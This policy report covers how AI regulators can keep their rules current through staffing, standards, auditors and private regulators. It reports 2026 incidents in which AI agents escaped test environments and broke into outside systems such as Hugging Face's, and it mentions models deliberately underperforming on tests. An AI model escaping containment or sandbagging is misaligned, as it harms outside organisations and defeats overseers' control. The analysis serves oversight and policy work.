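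| Body | Staff | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | About 145, with roughly 40 in the safety unit | €46.5 million in a 2025 comparison |
| AISI (UK) | About 250 in August 2025; now more than 100 technical staff | £66 million a year |
| CAISSI (US) | No clear public figure | $10–15 million a year, depending on the source |
| New York's new office | No clear public figure | Large developers share the costs |
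| California's agencies | No clear public figure | No clear public figure |

### Computing power and safe places to test

A regulator that wants to check a company's tests also needs computing power. AISI has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing facilities. In July 2026 it warned that lower-budget tests can understate what a model can do, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A regulator with a small computing budget could therefore run a company's test correctly and still underestimate the model's capabilities.

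Better software can save some of this money. AISI has published a free tool that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough. But computing is only part of the cost. A run on Zero Energy was cheap compared with the months of specialist work AISI needed to build it.

The regulator also needs somewhere safe to run dangerous tests. AISI changed the security of its test environment after agents took unauthorised actions during its cyber tests, and in October 2026 it said some of that work was unfinished. A smaller body would probably find this at least as hard. A regulator that can't contain the models it tests would do better to check a company's results on the company's own systems or pay a specialist to do the testing.

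### Someone to watch the frontier

The chairs of the safety chapter proposed a foresight unit so that someone at the AI Office would have the job of following advances in frontier AI. They wanted to staff it with people who had a strong record of technical work in that field and could work out what new developments meant for the office. Such a unit would help the office learn of better practices sooner.

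The AI Office has taken some steps in this direction. The Commission announced Abate's appointment as Lead Scientific Adviser on 31 July 2026, according to The Brussels Times, about nineteen months after applications closed. In November the office presented its review of technical developments to the AI Board and to its advisory forum, according to Uuk. It is unclear whether anyone now works on this full time. One adviser can't follow biology, cybersecurity and the monitoring of agents closely enough, and people with other duties will tend to put this work off when a company reports an incident.

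### How many models can the staff handle?

The calls for 100 or 200 staff are judgements by people who want strong enforcement. A rough calculation can show what the right number depends on, though all its figures except the size of the safety unit are assumptions.

Suppose the unit has 40 people, of whom 24 can review technical reports. If each of the 24 works 200 days a year, they have 4,800 person-days. Incidents, requests for information and meetings with companies take up 2,000 of these, and following research takes 400, or two people full time. In a year when the office revises the Code, the revision takes another 800, or four people full time, which leaves 1,600 for Model Reports.

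Suppose also that reviewing each model takes 80 person-days: 10 for reading the report and the company's framework, 20 for transcripts, 35 for checking or repeating the most important tests, and 15 for questions to the company, a written assessment and later updates. The unit could then handle 20 models a year.

| New models per year | Days needed for reviews | Days needed for all work | Reviewers needed | Days per model with 24 reviewers |
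|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 800 | 4,000 | 20 | 160 |
| 20 | 1,600 | 4,800 | 24 | 80 |
| 30 | 2,400 | 5,600 | 28 | 53 |
| 100 | 8,000 | 11,200 | 56 | 16 |
| 200 | 16,000 | 19,200 | 96 | 8 |

If ten providers, the middle of the range the chairs had in mind, each released two models a year, the present unit could just manage the reviews. With 15 providers, the top of that range, it would need four more reviewers, and the posts planned for 2027 could easily cover them. But if 200 models crossed the EU's threshold in one year, the unit would have eight days for each, enough to read the report and some transcripts but not to check many tests. Even a unit of 100 people, with the same proportion of reviewers, could handle only about 110 models a year.

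The result depends heavily on how long a review takes. At 40 days per model the present unit could handle 40 models, and at 160 days only ten. In a year without a revision it could handle 30 at the original rate. The calculation also understates the work under a law with a broad scope, because it assumes that incidents and meetings take the same time however many companies the law covers. But the Code allows less testing of a model similar to an existing one, so some reports should be quicker to review.

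The office could also review some models in depth and others only briefly. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI wants regulators to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). This would save much work if most of the models above the threshold are well behind the frontier. Choosing which risks to review is harder. In Dagens PS, Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warns the Commission against spending all its enforcement resources on cybersecurity and loss of control just because those risks are in the news. Narrowing the law's scope would let the office cover more kinds of risk for each model with the same staff.

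A law that mainly requires disclosure takes fewer staff to enforce. New York normally requires large developers to send the state a summary every three months of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Ten developers would send 40 summaries a year. If each took five days to read and follow up, the work would take 200 days, which one person could do in a year. That person would have time to check whether the summaries made sense, but not to repeat the tests behind them.

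### Using AI to do the regulator's work

AI tools could let the same staff review more models. The AI Office can ask companies for far more test transcripts than its officials could read. An AI model could flag those in which the tested model ran out of time, lacked a tool or seemed to be underperforming deliberately. It could also compare successive versions of a framework or summarise new research.

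If such tools halved the time needed for each review, the unit in the example could review 40 models a year instead of 20, but reviewing 200 as thoroughly would require its staff to work ten times as fast. AI tools could therefore help with a moderate increase in the number of models, but they are unlikely to make up for a threshold that covers far too many. Companies can also use AI to write longer reports, and reading these would take up some of the time saved.

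Governments are still learning how to use these tools. IGAS's *AI and the public administration* (2026), a report by French government inspectorates, found that departments were developing similar general tools with little coordination. It saw the most promise in specialised tools, such as those for detecting fraud, as long as staff helped to develop them. According to EconoTimes' *EU Advisers Urge Commission to Build AI Roles and Sandboxes* (2026), outside advisers urged the Commission in October 2026 to appoint AI officers by mid-2027 and to run trials in two or three volunteer departments by the end of 2027. The AI Office could reasonably volunteer, since it has more technical staff than most departments and a clear use for the tools.

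The main difficulty is that the best tools come from the companies the AI Office supervises. If the office used Anthropic's model to read OpenAI's Model Report, it would send one company's secrets to a competitor's product. A model might also rate its own developer's methods too favorably, and the bias could be hard to detect. A company could raise its prices or restrict access during a dispute. The Next Web reports that the office has already had trouble getting access to some frontier models for testing, including Anthropic's Mythos.

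The office could avoid much of this dependence by running an open-weight model on its own servers. Confidential reports would stay on those servers, and no company could switch the model off. The best open models are some months behind the closed ones, but that matters little for sorting transcripts. For harder judgements, the office could compare the answers of models from several developers and have its own staff check a random sample of the transcripts that none of the models flagged.

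## Using auditors, standards bodies and other outside experts

A regulator that can't hire enough specialists can use outside experts. It can have a standards body write the technical detail, require companies to hire auditors, license private firms to regulate on its behalf, or rely on guidance from an industry association. Whichever it chooses, someone has to decide what good practice is, and someone has to check that the outsiders are doing their job.

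| Outside body | Who decides what good practice is | Who checks the outsider | How a better method gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards body | Committees of experts, many of them from companies | In the EU, the Commission, before it recognises a standard | The committee writes a new edition |
| Independent auditor | Mostly the developer in Illinois; largely the auditor in California | Nobody in particular in Illinois; a state agency in California | The developer rewrites its framework, or the auditor changes its tests |
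| Licensed private regulator | The private regulator, within goals set by the government | The government, which can withdraw the licence | The private regulator changes its rules |
| Industry association | Its members | Usually nobody outside the industry | The members agree on new guidance |

### The EU's late standards

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that the European Commission asks a European standards body to write. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* explains that an AI system built to such a standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act, provided the standard's reference appears in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission makes the final decision on publishing the reference, after checking whether the standard accurately reflects the law.

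In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, to write standards for high-risk AI systems. According to a timeline from the Council of the EU, they originally had until April 2025. But the AI Act was not final until the summer of 2024, so the drafters spent more than a year working from a text that could still change and then had about nine months left. In the second quarter of 2025 the Commission issued a new request with a deadline of August 2026, the month the Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to begin.

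The drafters couldn't simply copy existing international standards, because ISO 31000 defines risk by its effect on an organisation's objectives, while the AI Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and rights. They also had to reach consensus among experts from many countries on texts that would suit products as different as recruitment software and medical devices.

A draft standard normally goes through a public enquiry, in which national bodies comment and vote, and then a formal vote. In October 2025, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the formal vote if the enquiry went well and to deal with any comments in the next version, which the committee would start preparing immediately after publication. They called this "an exceptional and temporary measure" (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). It means publishing a first edition with known faults, which is reasonable in a fast-moving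 field if the second edition does follow soon.

The shortcut came too late to keep the August 2026 date. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties, and Virkkunen said this was "not about backing down from the rules", according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. She wanted the standards and guidelines to be ready first. The Omnibus then moved the duties for uses such as recruitment, education and border control from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It moved those for AI safety components in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to Mondaq (2026).

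The EU had therefore made the start date of part of its law depend on the schedule of two private associations. Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies miss their deadline, but the Commission was already struggling to hire the technical staff it would have needed to draft them.

At least one of the standards, EN 18286 on quality management, is now in use. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The process took 41 months from the Commission's first request. The cybersecurity standard is further behind. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN 18282* shows that it went to public enquiry in May 2026, more than eight months late, and lists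 publication for 12 January 2027. The delay matters more for cybersecurity, because attacks on AI systems change much faster than the way a company assigns responsibility for quality.

Updates to standards will take time too. The Commission cites a particular edition of a standard in the Official Journal, so companies that follow a newer edition aren't presumed to comply until the Commission has assessed and cited it. EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to legal effect.

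These standards cover high-risk systems, not frontier models. Providers of frontier models can rely on the Code of Practice until a harmonised standard exists for those models. If the Commission ordered one in January 2027 and it took as long as EN 18286, companies could start using it in June 2030. By then the Code should have been reviewed at least once, and probably twice.

Industry can also dominate a standards committee, because companies can afford to pay experts to attend years of meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half the members of the committee writing the AI Act standards worked for companies or consultancies. In the same month, an organisation questioned the Commission about the committee's mix of experts and the transparency of the process, and it later complained to the European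 Ombudsman. The committee has since set up a task group to bring in a wider range of people. The main protection is still the Commission's own check, which works only if its staff can recognise a weak standard.

### Illinois: auditing a company against its own promises

Standards describe what a company should do, but someone still has to check whether it does. Illinois' SB 315 requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first counts as large, whichever is later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their processes work.

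How much an audit can show depends on what the auditor tests against. The final text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* calls for an audit of compliance with its section on safety frameworks. As in California and New York, the developer writes the framework itself, so the auditor mostly compares the company's conduct with its own framework. The act also requires the auditor to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards cover matters like gathering evidence and staying independent, but they don't specify how long a safeguard should withstand an attack.

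Suppose a developer promises in its framework to have outside experts attack its biological filter before each release. The experts get past it in ten minutes. The developer follows its internal procedure for weighing the result and releases the model anyway. If the framework sets no minimum standard for the filter, the auditor can truthfully report that the developer complied.

The developer also controls most of the updating, because the standard the auditor applies improves when the developer improves its framework. Illinois does not license auditors or write criteria for them. From 2029, the state's emergency management agency must publish a yearly report, in which it may recommend changes to the act, but the legislature would have to pass them.

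The audit should still catch a company that quietly skips the tests it promised. The auditor can read unredacted documents, must describe every material departure from the requirements, and must assess whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. But the developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The developer sends the state only a redacted copy of the report, so an official who doubts a conclusion may not be able to see the evidence behind it.

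The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result, but an auditor who wants the contract again next year has a reason to be lenient. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment on this problem with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had some readings retaken. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a plant that should have failed, and the plants cut their pollution.

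Illinois could adopt much of this cheaply. It already charges large developers for the cost of running the act, so it could collect audit fees the same way and assign the auditors itself. Repeating some of the auditors' tests would be harder, because the state would need people who could run them.

It is also unclear whether enough qualified auditors will exist by 2028. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that there is no independent private market for this work yet. The advocacy group wants the government to do the checking at first and gradually hand it over to firms it has approved, while always keeping the power to step in. Illinois has instead created demand for audits before anyone has approved auditors.

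### California: registering and designating auditors

California has started with the auditors. On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws about them, although neither makes any developer hire one.

California's registration law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a public register of auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may check whether an AI system's internal controls comply with state law. They may not audit their own work or negotiate for a job with the company during an audit. Anyone who held a relevant job at the company in the previous twelve months can't take part. These rules resemble the ones accountants follow and are unlikely to go out of date.

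AB 1405 relies on "widely recognized industry standards" for the content of an audit, where suitable ones are available. Each auditor must tell the agency which standards it uses and why it considers its methods reliable, and must report material changes within 90 days. The agency can adopt further professional standards by regulation. Few widely recognised standards exist for frontier models, so auditors will at first have to decide much of an audit's content themselves.

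Even a register of auditors costs money to run. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) cites a state agency's estimate that an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, close to the entire budget of the federal centre that tests frontier models.

The other law, SB 813, allows the same agency to designate auditors with special expertise as "independent verification organizations". According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methods. The agency must publish its criteria for selecting applicants by 1 January 2028 and review them regularly to reflect new technology and emerging best practices. It can also suspend or remove an organisation, for example over a conflict of interest or a failure to follow appropriate standards.

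This could make updating fast. An organisation that developed a better test for jailbreaks could apparently start using it at once and describe it in its next annual report to the agency and the legislature. But two organisations could use very different tests, and the law sets no minimum for either. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes an earlier version of the law, under which a state commission would have written minimum standards for legal compliance and "advanced safety standards" based on emerging best practices. Legislators later dropped the commission and its standards.

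The agency must also consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Competitors may readily point out flaws in one another's methods, but they share an interest in requirements they can all meet cheaply. The safety experts will need enough seats and time to argue with the companies' engineers.

The system is voluntary for companies (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). Under the law, an audit is relevant in a lawsuit over harm but does not decide the case. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that the two laws were a first step towards audit requirements. If California later requires audits, it will at least have a list of auditors and some experience of judging them.

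### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed an accord on "super intelligence". AP reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord applies to companies in states without an audit law, and does so more than a year before Illinois requires its first audit.

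But the accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". A company that dismissed an inconvenient auditor would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, whereas Illinois can fine a company up to $1 million for going without an audit. Political pressure can work quickly, but it depends on who is in office and what else they want from the companies.

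### Private regulators that compete for clients

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would give outsiders much more responsibility. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they propose that the government decide what regulation should achieve and leave the methods to private firms. For example, it might set a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It would license firms that could show they were able to meet that target, and require every car company to buy regulation from one of them. Each licensed firm would write the detailed rules, monitor its clients and penalise violations. The government would check the results and withdraw the licence of any firm that fell short.

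Such a system could update its rules faster than a legislature or a public agency. A private regulator could change its tests without a public consultation, and pay the salaries that AI specialists can get elsewhere. It would also have a reason to invent better methods, because achieving the same safety with less disruption could win it clients from its rivals. And it could work in several countries, so governments wouldn't each have to build the same expertise.

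California briefly considered something similar. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the first version of the bill would have let the Attorney General designate private regulators for renewable three-year terms. Each regulator would have set its own requirements, certified AI models that met them and withdrawn certificates from models that fell short. In a lawsuit over injury or damage, a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. Legislators removed both the private regulators and the presumption.

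Critics of regulatory markets worry that companies will shop around for the easiest regulator. This happened with credit rating agencies, private firms whose ratings American financial rules relied on. Banks that sold mortgage securities chose and paid the agency that rated them. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

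Hadfield and Clark answer that the government holds every private regulator to the same outcome. A regulator can attract clients by being cheaper or more efficient, but if it does so by being lax, its results will get worse and it will lose its licence and all its clients. This is convincing for self-driving cars, because accidents are frequent enough to measure.

It is much less convincing for catastrophes. Suppose a lax regulator has two clients, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, while a strict regulator has two clients with a 0.1% chance each. After five years, there is a 90% chance that the lax regulator's clients have caused no catastrophe, compared with 99% for the strict regulator's. The government would most likely see two perfect records and have no reason to withdraw either licence.

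The government would therefore have to judge private regulators by something it could measure sooner, such as how long their clients' safeguards withstand experts' attempts to break them. Someone independent of the private regulators would have to run those tests, and the government would have to know when the tests themselves were out of date. The small number of frontier developers would also make it hard for private regulators to be strict. If three private regulators shared ten clients, each would have about three and would lose about a third of its income if it offended one of them. The government could reduce that pressure by assigning clients to regulators, as the researchers in Gujarat assigned auditors to plants, but this would weaken the competition that encourages better methods.

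### Industry associations

An industry association can work out new guidance quickly because its members already have the experts and the data. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. It publishes technical reports on how to test models and apply mitigations, and its members have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. A regulator could learn a lot from this work, but the members decide what to publish, and the Forum can't fine a company that ignores its advice.

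After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect each member. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees argues that this improved safety because every operator knew that an accident at one plant could ruin them all. The government's regulator also backed the institute. Managers at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania resisted the institute's criticism for years, and the plant changed only after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut it down in 1987.

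The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had no sanctions for non-compliance when Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied it in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Members had promised to improve their environmental performance, but they improved more slowly than companies outside the programme. Weak performers could join, benefit from the programme's reputation and change little.

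AI developers have some of the same reasons to cooperate as nuclear operators, since a catastrophe caused by one company's model would probably bring strict rules for all of them. But American electricity companies mostly served separate areas in the 1980s, so they lost little by helping one another. AI developers compete for the same customers, so each has more reason to keep its best methods secret or to release a model before the others are ready.

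### What went wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation shows how an experienced regulator can rely on outsiders so heavily that it no longer understands what it is approving. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft manufacturers' employees do part of its certification work. These employees check designs for the FAA, but the manufacturer pays them. By November 2016, the FAA had handed 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. About 45 FAA staff oversaw roughly 1,500 Boeing employees who did this kind of work.

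The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push its nose down without any action by the pilots. In the original design, MCAS worked only at high speed and could move part of the tail by 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended it to low speeds and let it move that part by up to 2.5 degrees. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. Key FAA staff didn't know about the change, and the agency agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

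A faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. In October 2019, a review by aviation authorities from ten jurisdictions, including the FAA, found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate.

Lack of knowledge was only part of the problem. A congressional committee disclosed in December 2019 that, after the first crash, FAA staff had estimated there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet without a fix. The FAA could see the danger by then, but it did not act in time, letting the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software.

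In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but limited it. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information and may not interfere with employees who work on the FAA's behalf. The FAA must approve those employees individually and assign them advisers from its own staff. It may not delegate decisions about critical design features until it has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. Congress also authorised money to hire more engineers and software experts.

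The changes have not completely solved the problem. In February 2024 an expert panel created by the act reported that Boeing's reorganisation had made retaliation against these employees less likely but had not ruled it out.

### How much expertise a regulator has to keep

The FAA needed to notice that MCAS had become a different system from the one it first reviewed, and to have someone who understood why that mattered, but it didn't need to repeat all of Boeing's work. An AI regulator faces the same problem when a developer changes a model after an audit, for instance by giving an agent new tools or removing a layer of monitoring. The regulator could require developers to report such changes. It could also do the first review of any new type of safeguard and leave later checks to auditors. Embedded evaluators could alert the regulator to changes sooner, but it would still need staff who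 could judge which ones were important.

A regulator also has to repeat some of the outsiders' work, or it won't know whether to trust the rest. The earlier example of the AI Office's safety unit shows roughly how many staff this takes. Reviewing 20 models a year at 80 days each takes 1,600 working days, or eight people. If auditors did the reviews, and the office repeated a quarter of them in full and spent ten days on each of the other reports, it would need 550 days, or about three people.

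But three people are unlikely to know enough about biological weapons, cyberattacks, the security of model weights and the monitoring of agents. If the office wanted two specialists in each field, so that they could check each other's judgement, it would again need eight people, and using auditors would not have reduced the number of staff it needed.

With 200 models, however, full reviews would take 80 people, while checking the auditors in the same way would take 28, easily enough to cover every field. Auditors can therefore save a regulator a lot of work if the law covers many models. If it covers only a few frontier models, the regulator needs nearly the same experts whether or not it hires auditors, and the main benefit of using outsiders is a second opinion.

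## Testing whether regulators keep up: the agent intrusions of 2026

A regulator can issue guidance, hold meetings and publish reports while its requirements fall further behind. To detect this, a legislature needs a few measures, ideally chosen in advance. The five below are simple to calculate, but each can mislead. In the summer of 2026, several companies' AI agents got out of their tests and into other organisations' systems, and the response to these intrusions is a first chance to try the measures on frontier AI.

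### Five measures

The most direct measure is update lag, the number of months each better practice takes to become binding. An average can mislead because it leaves out practices that have not yet become binding. Suppose a regulator made three practices binding after 6, 10 and 14 months, while two others are still waiting after 30 and 40 months. The average for the first three is 10 months, which looks good, but the median for all five is 14. The median would stay at 14 however long the last two took, so the regulator should also list every practice that is still waiting.

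The legislature can also compare what a rule requires with what the median and best companies do. Suppose a rule requires safeguards that withstand expert attack for two hours. If the median developer's safeguards hold for five hours and the best developer's for 20, the rule is well behind and changes little. If the median developer's hold for only half an hour, the rule is ahead of most companies and the problem is enforcement. The comparison is less useful where the whole industry is weak, because a rule can match the best company and still require too little.

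Incidents can reveal weaknesses common to all the companies. Officials can list a year's serious incidents, find the main cause of each, and calculate the share whose cause was not covered by any requirement in force at the time. If three incidents out of twelve had such a cause, the share is 25%. Vague rules do far too well on this test, since a duty to take "appropriate" measures covers almost any cause. Officials should therefore count a cause as covered only if an inspector could have used the requirement to find fault with the company before the incident. The share also leaves out incidents that nobody noticed or reported.

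The age of the methods a rule names is quick to work out, but old methods are not always bad. A rule that two people must approve access to a secret may still be sound after fifty years, while a test such as The Last Ones can stop distinguishing between strong models within months. For tests, a more useful measure is when the test last separated a leading model from a weaker one. Age cannot be used to assess a rule written entirely in open terms, because such a rule names no methods.

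Finally, anyone can calculate the share of due reviews that a regulator finished on time. But a regulator can finish every review on time and change nothing, so anyone measuring this should also record what each review changed.

### The intrusions and the response

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped the environment where their hacking skills were being tested and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The attack began on 9 July, according to Hardwareluxx, and Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents. ECO puts the number of agents at more than 700. Anthropic then found three cases of its own, and Meta and Google also disclosed that their models had entered real organisations' systems during tests.

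The intrusions showed that testing a capable agent can harm outsiders long before the model is released. Test environments therefore need stronger containment, and someone has to monitor the agents during tests. AISI's own containment also failed that month, so the problem was not limited to companies.

| 2026 | Companies | Public bodies |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face intrusion; Anthropic reviews its past tests and discloses three cases (30 July) | The AI Office cannot yet enforce the rules |
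| August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in part of its training (18 August); Anthropic says it has halted external cyber evaluations and paused some riskier training (31 August) | The AI Office's powers begin (2 August); EU rules on evaluating models and imposing fines take effect (10 August); the AI Office sends its first formal requests (24 August) |
| September | OpenAI calls for safety cases before frontier training runs continue; it pauses training of its most capable models after another incident (by 25 September) and withdraws its next model | California enacts two laws on auditors (9 September); a US senator opens an inquiry into OpenAI over the intrusion |
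| October to early December | OpenAI and Anthropic reply to the AI Office's questions | The EU's Scientific Panel holds a special meeting (9 October); the AI Office sends OpenAI and Anthropic requests (October) and further questions (6 November); the Commission considers formal proceedings |

Companies also introduced new monitoring. The AI Office asked about containment quite early, 46 days after the attack on Hugging Face began. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites a speech in which Virkkunen said the first requests had covered security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of. According to a Euronews report that Constantin had not independently verified, both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but it judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Scientific Panel's October meeting covered loss of control,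 the difficulty of monitoring models, and AI that improves itself, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

None of the texts that the EU published or began to apply in these months sets a new standard for containment. The August regulation, which the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces, covers procedure, such as how a company must give the Commission access to a model. The European Commission's October report covers responsibility for risk inside companies. The provisions that began to apply on 2 December cover intimate images, child sexual abuse material and the marking of AI-generated content, as William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains.

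Other public action after July was not necessarily a response to the intrusions. California's legislators had been working on the auditor laws since before the summer. The law firm TLT (2026) reports that Florida asked a court in September to restrict OpenAI's future models, but as part of a child-safety lawsuit. TLT also reports that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority warned financial firms that frontier AI was finding software flaws faster than many of them could respond. The warning may help possible victims, but it puts no duty on developers.

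Inquiries also began in Australia, and Virkkunen told journalists that several American states were investigating. By early December, none of these inquiries appeared to have produced a new requirement.

### Outdated rules and unenforced ones

A legislature can fix a weak rule by rewriting it, but rewriting doesn't help when a company ignores a good rule or a regulator never checks compliance. To tell these problems apart, an investigator can ask whether a rule covered the conduct at the time, whether full compliance would have been enough to prevent the failure, whether the company complied, and whether anyone checked. The answers differ for each part of the 2026 failures.

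Containment is the least clear. The Code lists sandboxes, isolated environments such as virtual machines, among its security measures. The companies had run their agents in test environments that were supposed to be isolated, so they could say they had followed the wording. But the Code, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, also requires signatories to take account of their models' "current and expected capabilities" when they set their security goal. A sandbox that can hold a weak model is hardly adequate for an agent whose hacking skills the company is trying to measure. On this reading, the Code's wording was good enough and the companies fell short of it.

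However, the Code's sandboxes are meant to stop a model from copying its own weights out of the company, so that measure does not clearly cover an agent that attacks someone else without moving its weights. The Code covers such an attack mainly through its general duties. Signatories must assess the risks of loss of control and cyber offence, and may continue developing a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. The AI Office could clarify the duty with guidance that test environments must protect outsiders as well as the company's own secrets.

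The text on detection was more specific, requiring signatories to install tools that detect suspicious activity on all their networks and devices, and to have a security team respond to alerts. Such tools should have a good chance of detecting an agent that is attacking another organisation, but Anthropic found its three cases only by going back through old test runs. Unless those tests ran on someone else's systems, this looks like a failure to follow an adequate requirement.

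The Code's rules on learning from incidents were also ahead of events. Its trigger for reassessing a framework also covers serious incidents and near misses involving another company's similar model. The Hugging Face intrusion therefore gave Google and xAI, as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, strong grounds to check whether their frameworks were still adequate. Meta has not signed the Code, so it does not have this duty.

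But the Code sets no deadline for finishing such a reassessment and doesn't require companies to publish it. The AI Office could ask every signatory when it last reassessed its framework and what it changed. A company with capable agents that had not done so by December would struggle to explain why.

It is unclear whether the companies met the Code's five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) reports that both companies had informed EU officials by August, but the dates of their reports are not public. A company that knew about a case and did not report it in time broke an adequate rule, but if it had not noticed the case, the failure was in detection.

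The AI Office could not have punished either company in July, but from August it had the powers to do so and a procedure for using them. By early December it had only asked questions. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who say the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January. Bloomberg adds that the proceedings could worsen relations with the United States, where President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies. Clearer wording in the Code would not remove that political pressure.

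### Where the law itself fell short

The AI Act's exemption for research and testing before release seems to be the part of the law that fits agents worst, because an agent that can hack may do harm while its developer is still testing it. The exemption makes sense for products that can harm people only once they start using them.

The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, as Hardwareluxx notes, and it would not help a company testing a model already on the market. According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, so formal proceedings would probably test the exemption. If the EU's courts rejected the Commission's view that the Act can apply to an escaped model, guidance could not fix the problem and legislators would have to amend the Act.

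Lawyers had seen a closely related problem before the intrusions. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) examined whether the Act covers a company's own use of a model it has not released. He analysed four ways to read the Act as covering such use, and the arguments against. His memorandum came out seven months before the attack on Hugging Face, so the Commission could have published its own view in time for companies to act on it.

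California's SB 53 may not require a company to report that hundreds of its agents broke into another company's systems. Kodama and Chen list four kinds of critical safety incident under the law: death or injury from loss of control, a catastrophic risk that materialises, access to model weights that leads to death or injury, and a model that deceptively subverts its developer's controls. The Hugging Face intrusion caused no reported deaths or injuries, so the most plausible category is deception. The law excludes behaviour in tests designed to elicit deception, but that exclusion probably doesn't apply here because OpenAI was testing hacking. However, an agent can break out of a test without deceiving its developer, so the intrusion may not fit this category either.

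SB 53 requires large developers to assess and manage the risks of autonomous cyberattacks and of models that evade control. Under the existing law, the state could fine a developer for failing to isolate its tests if the developer had promised to do so in its published framework. Without that promise, the state would have much less to enforce.

New York's RAISE Act was not yet in force. It closely resembles California's law apart from its shorter reporting deadline, so New York may face the same question about what counts as an incident. The state's new office might be able to add intrusions like these by making a rule, without waiting for the legislature.

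### Applying the measures

The share of incidents that no requirement covered depends heavily on how one reads the law. Of the four intrusions, one was OpenAI's and three were Anthropic's. If the Code's duties on security and risk assessment extend to attacks on outsiders, they covered all four and the share is 0%. If they don't, or if the Act exempts all such tests, no enforceable requirement covered any of them and the share is 100%. A stricter question is whether an inspector could have found fault beforehand. In June 2026 an inspector could have asked OpenAI whether its test environment would contain a skilled attacker, and the Code's wording on capabilities would have supported the question. The Code therefore probably covered the cause, at least for companies that had signed it.

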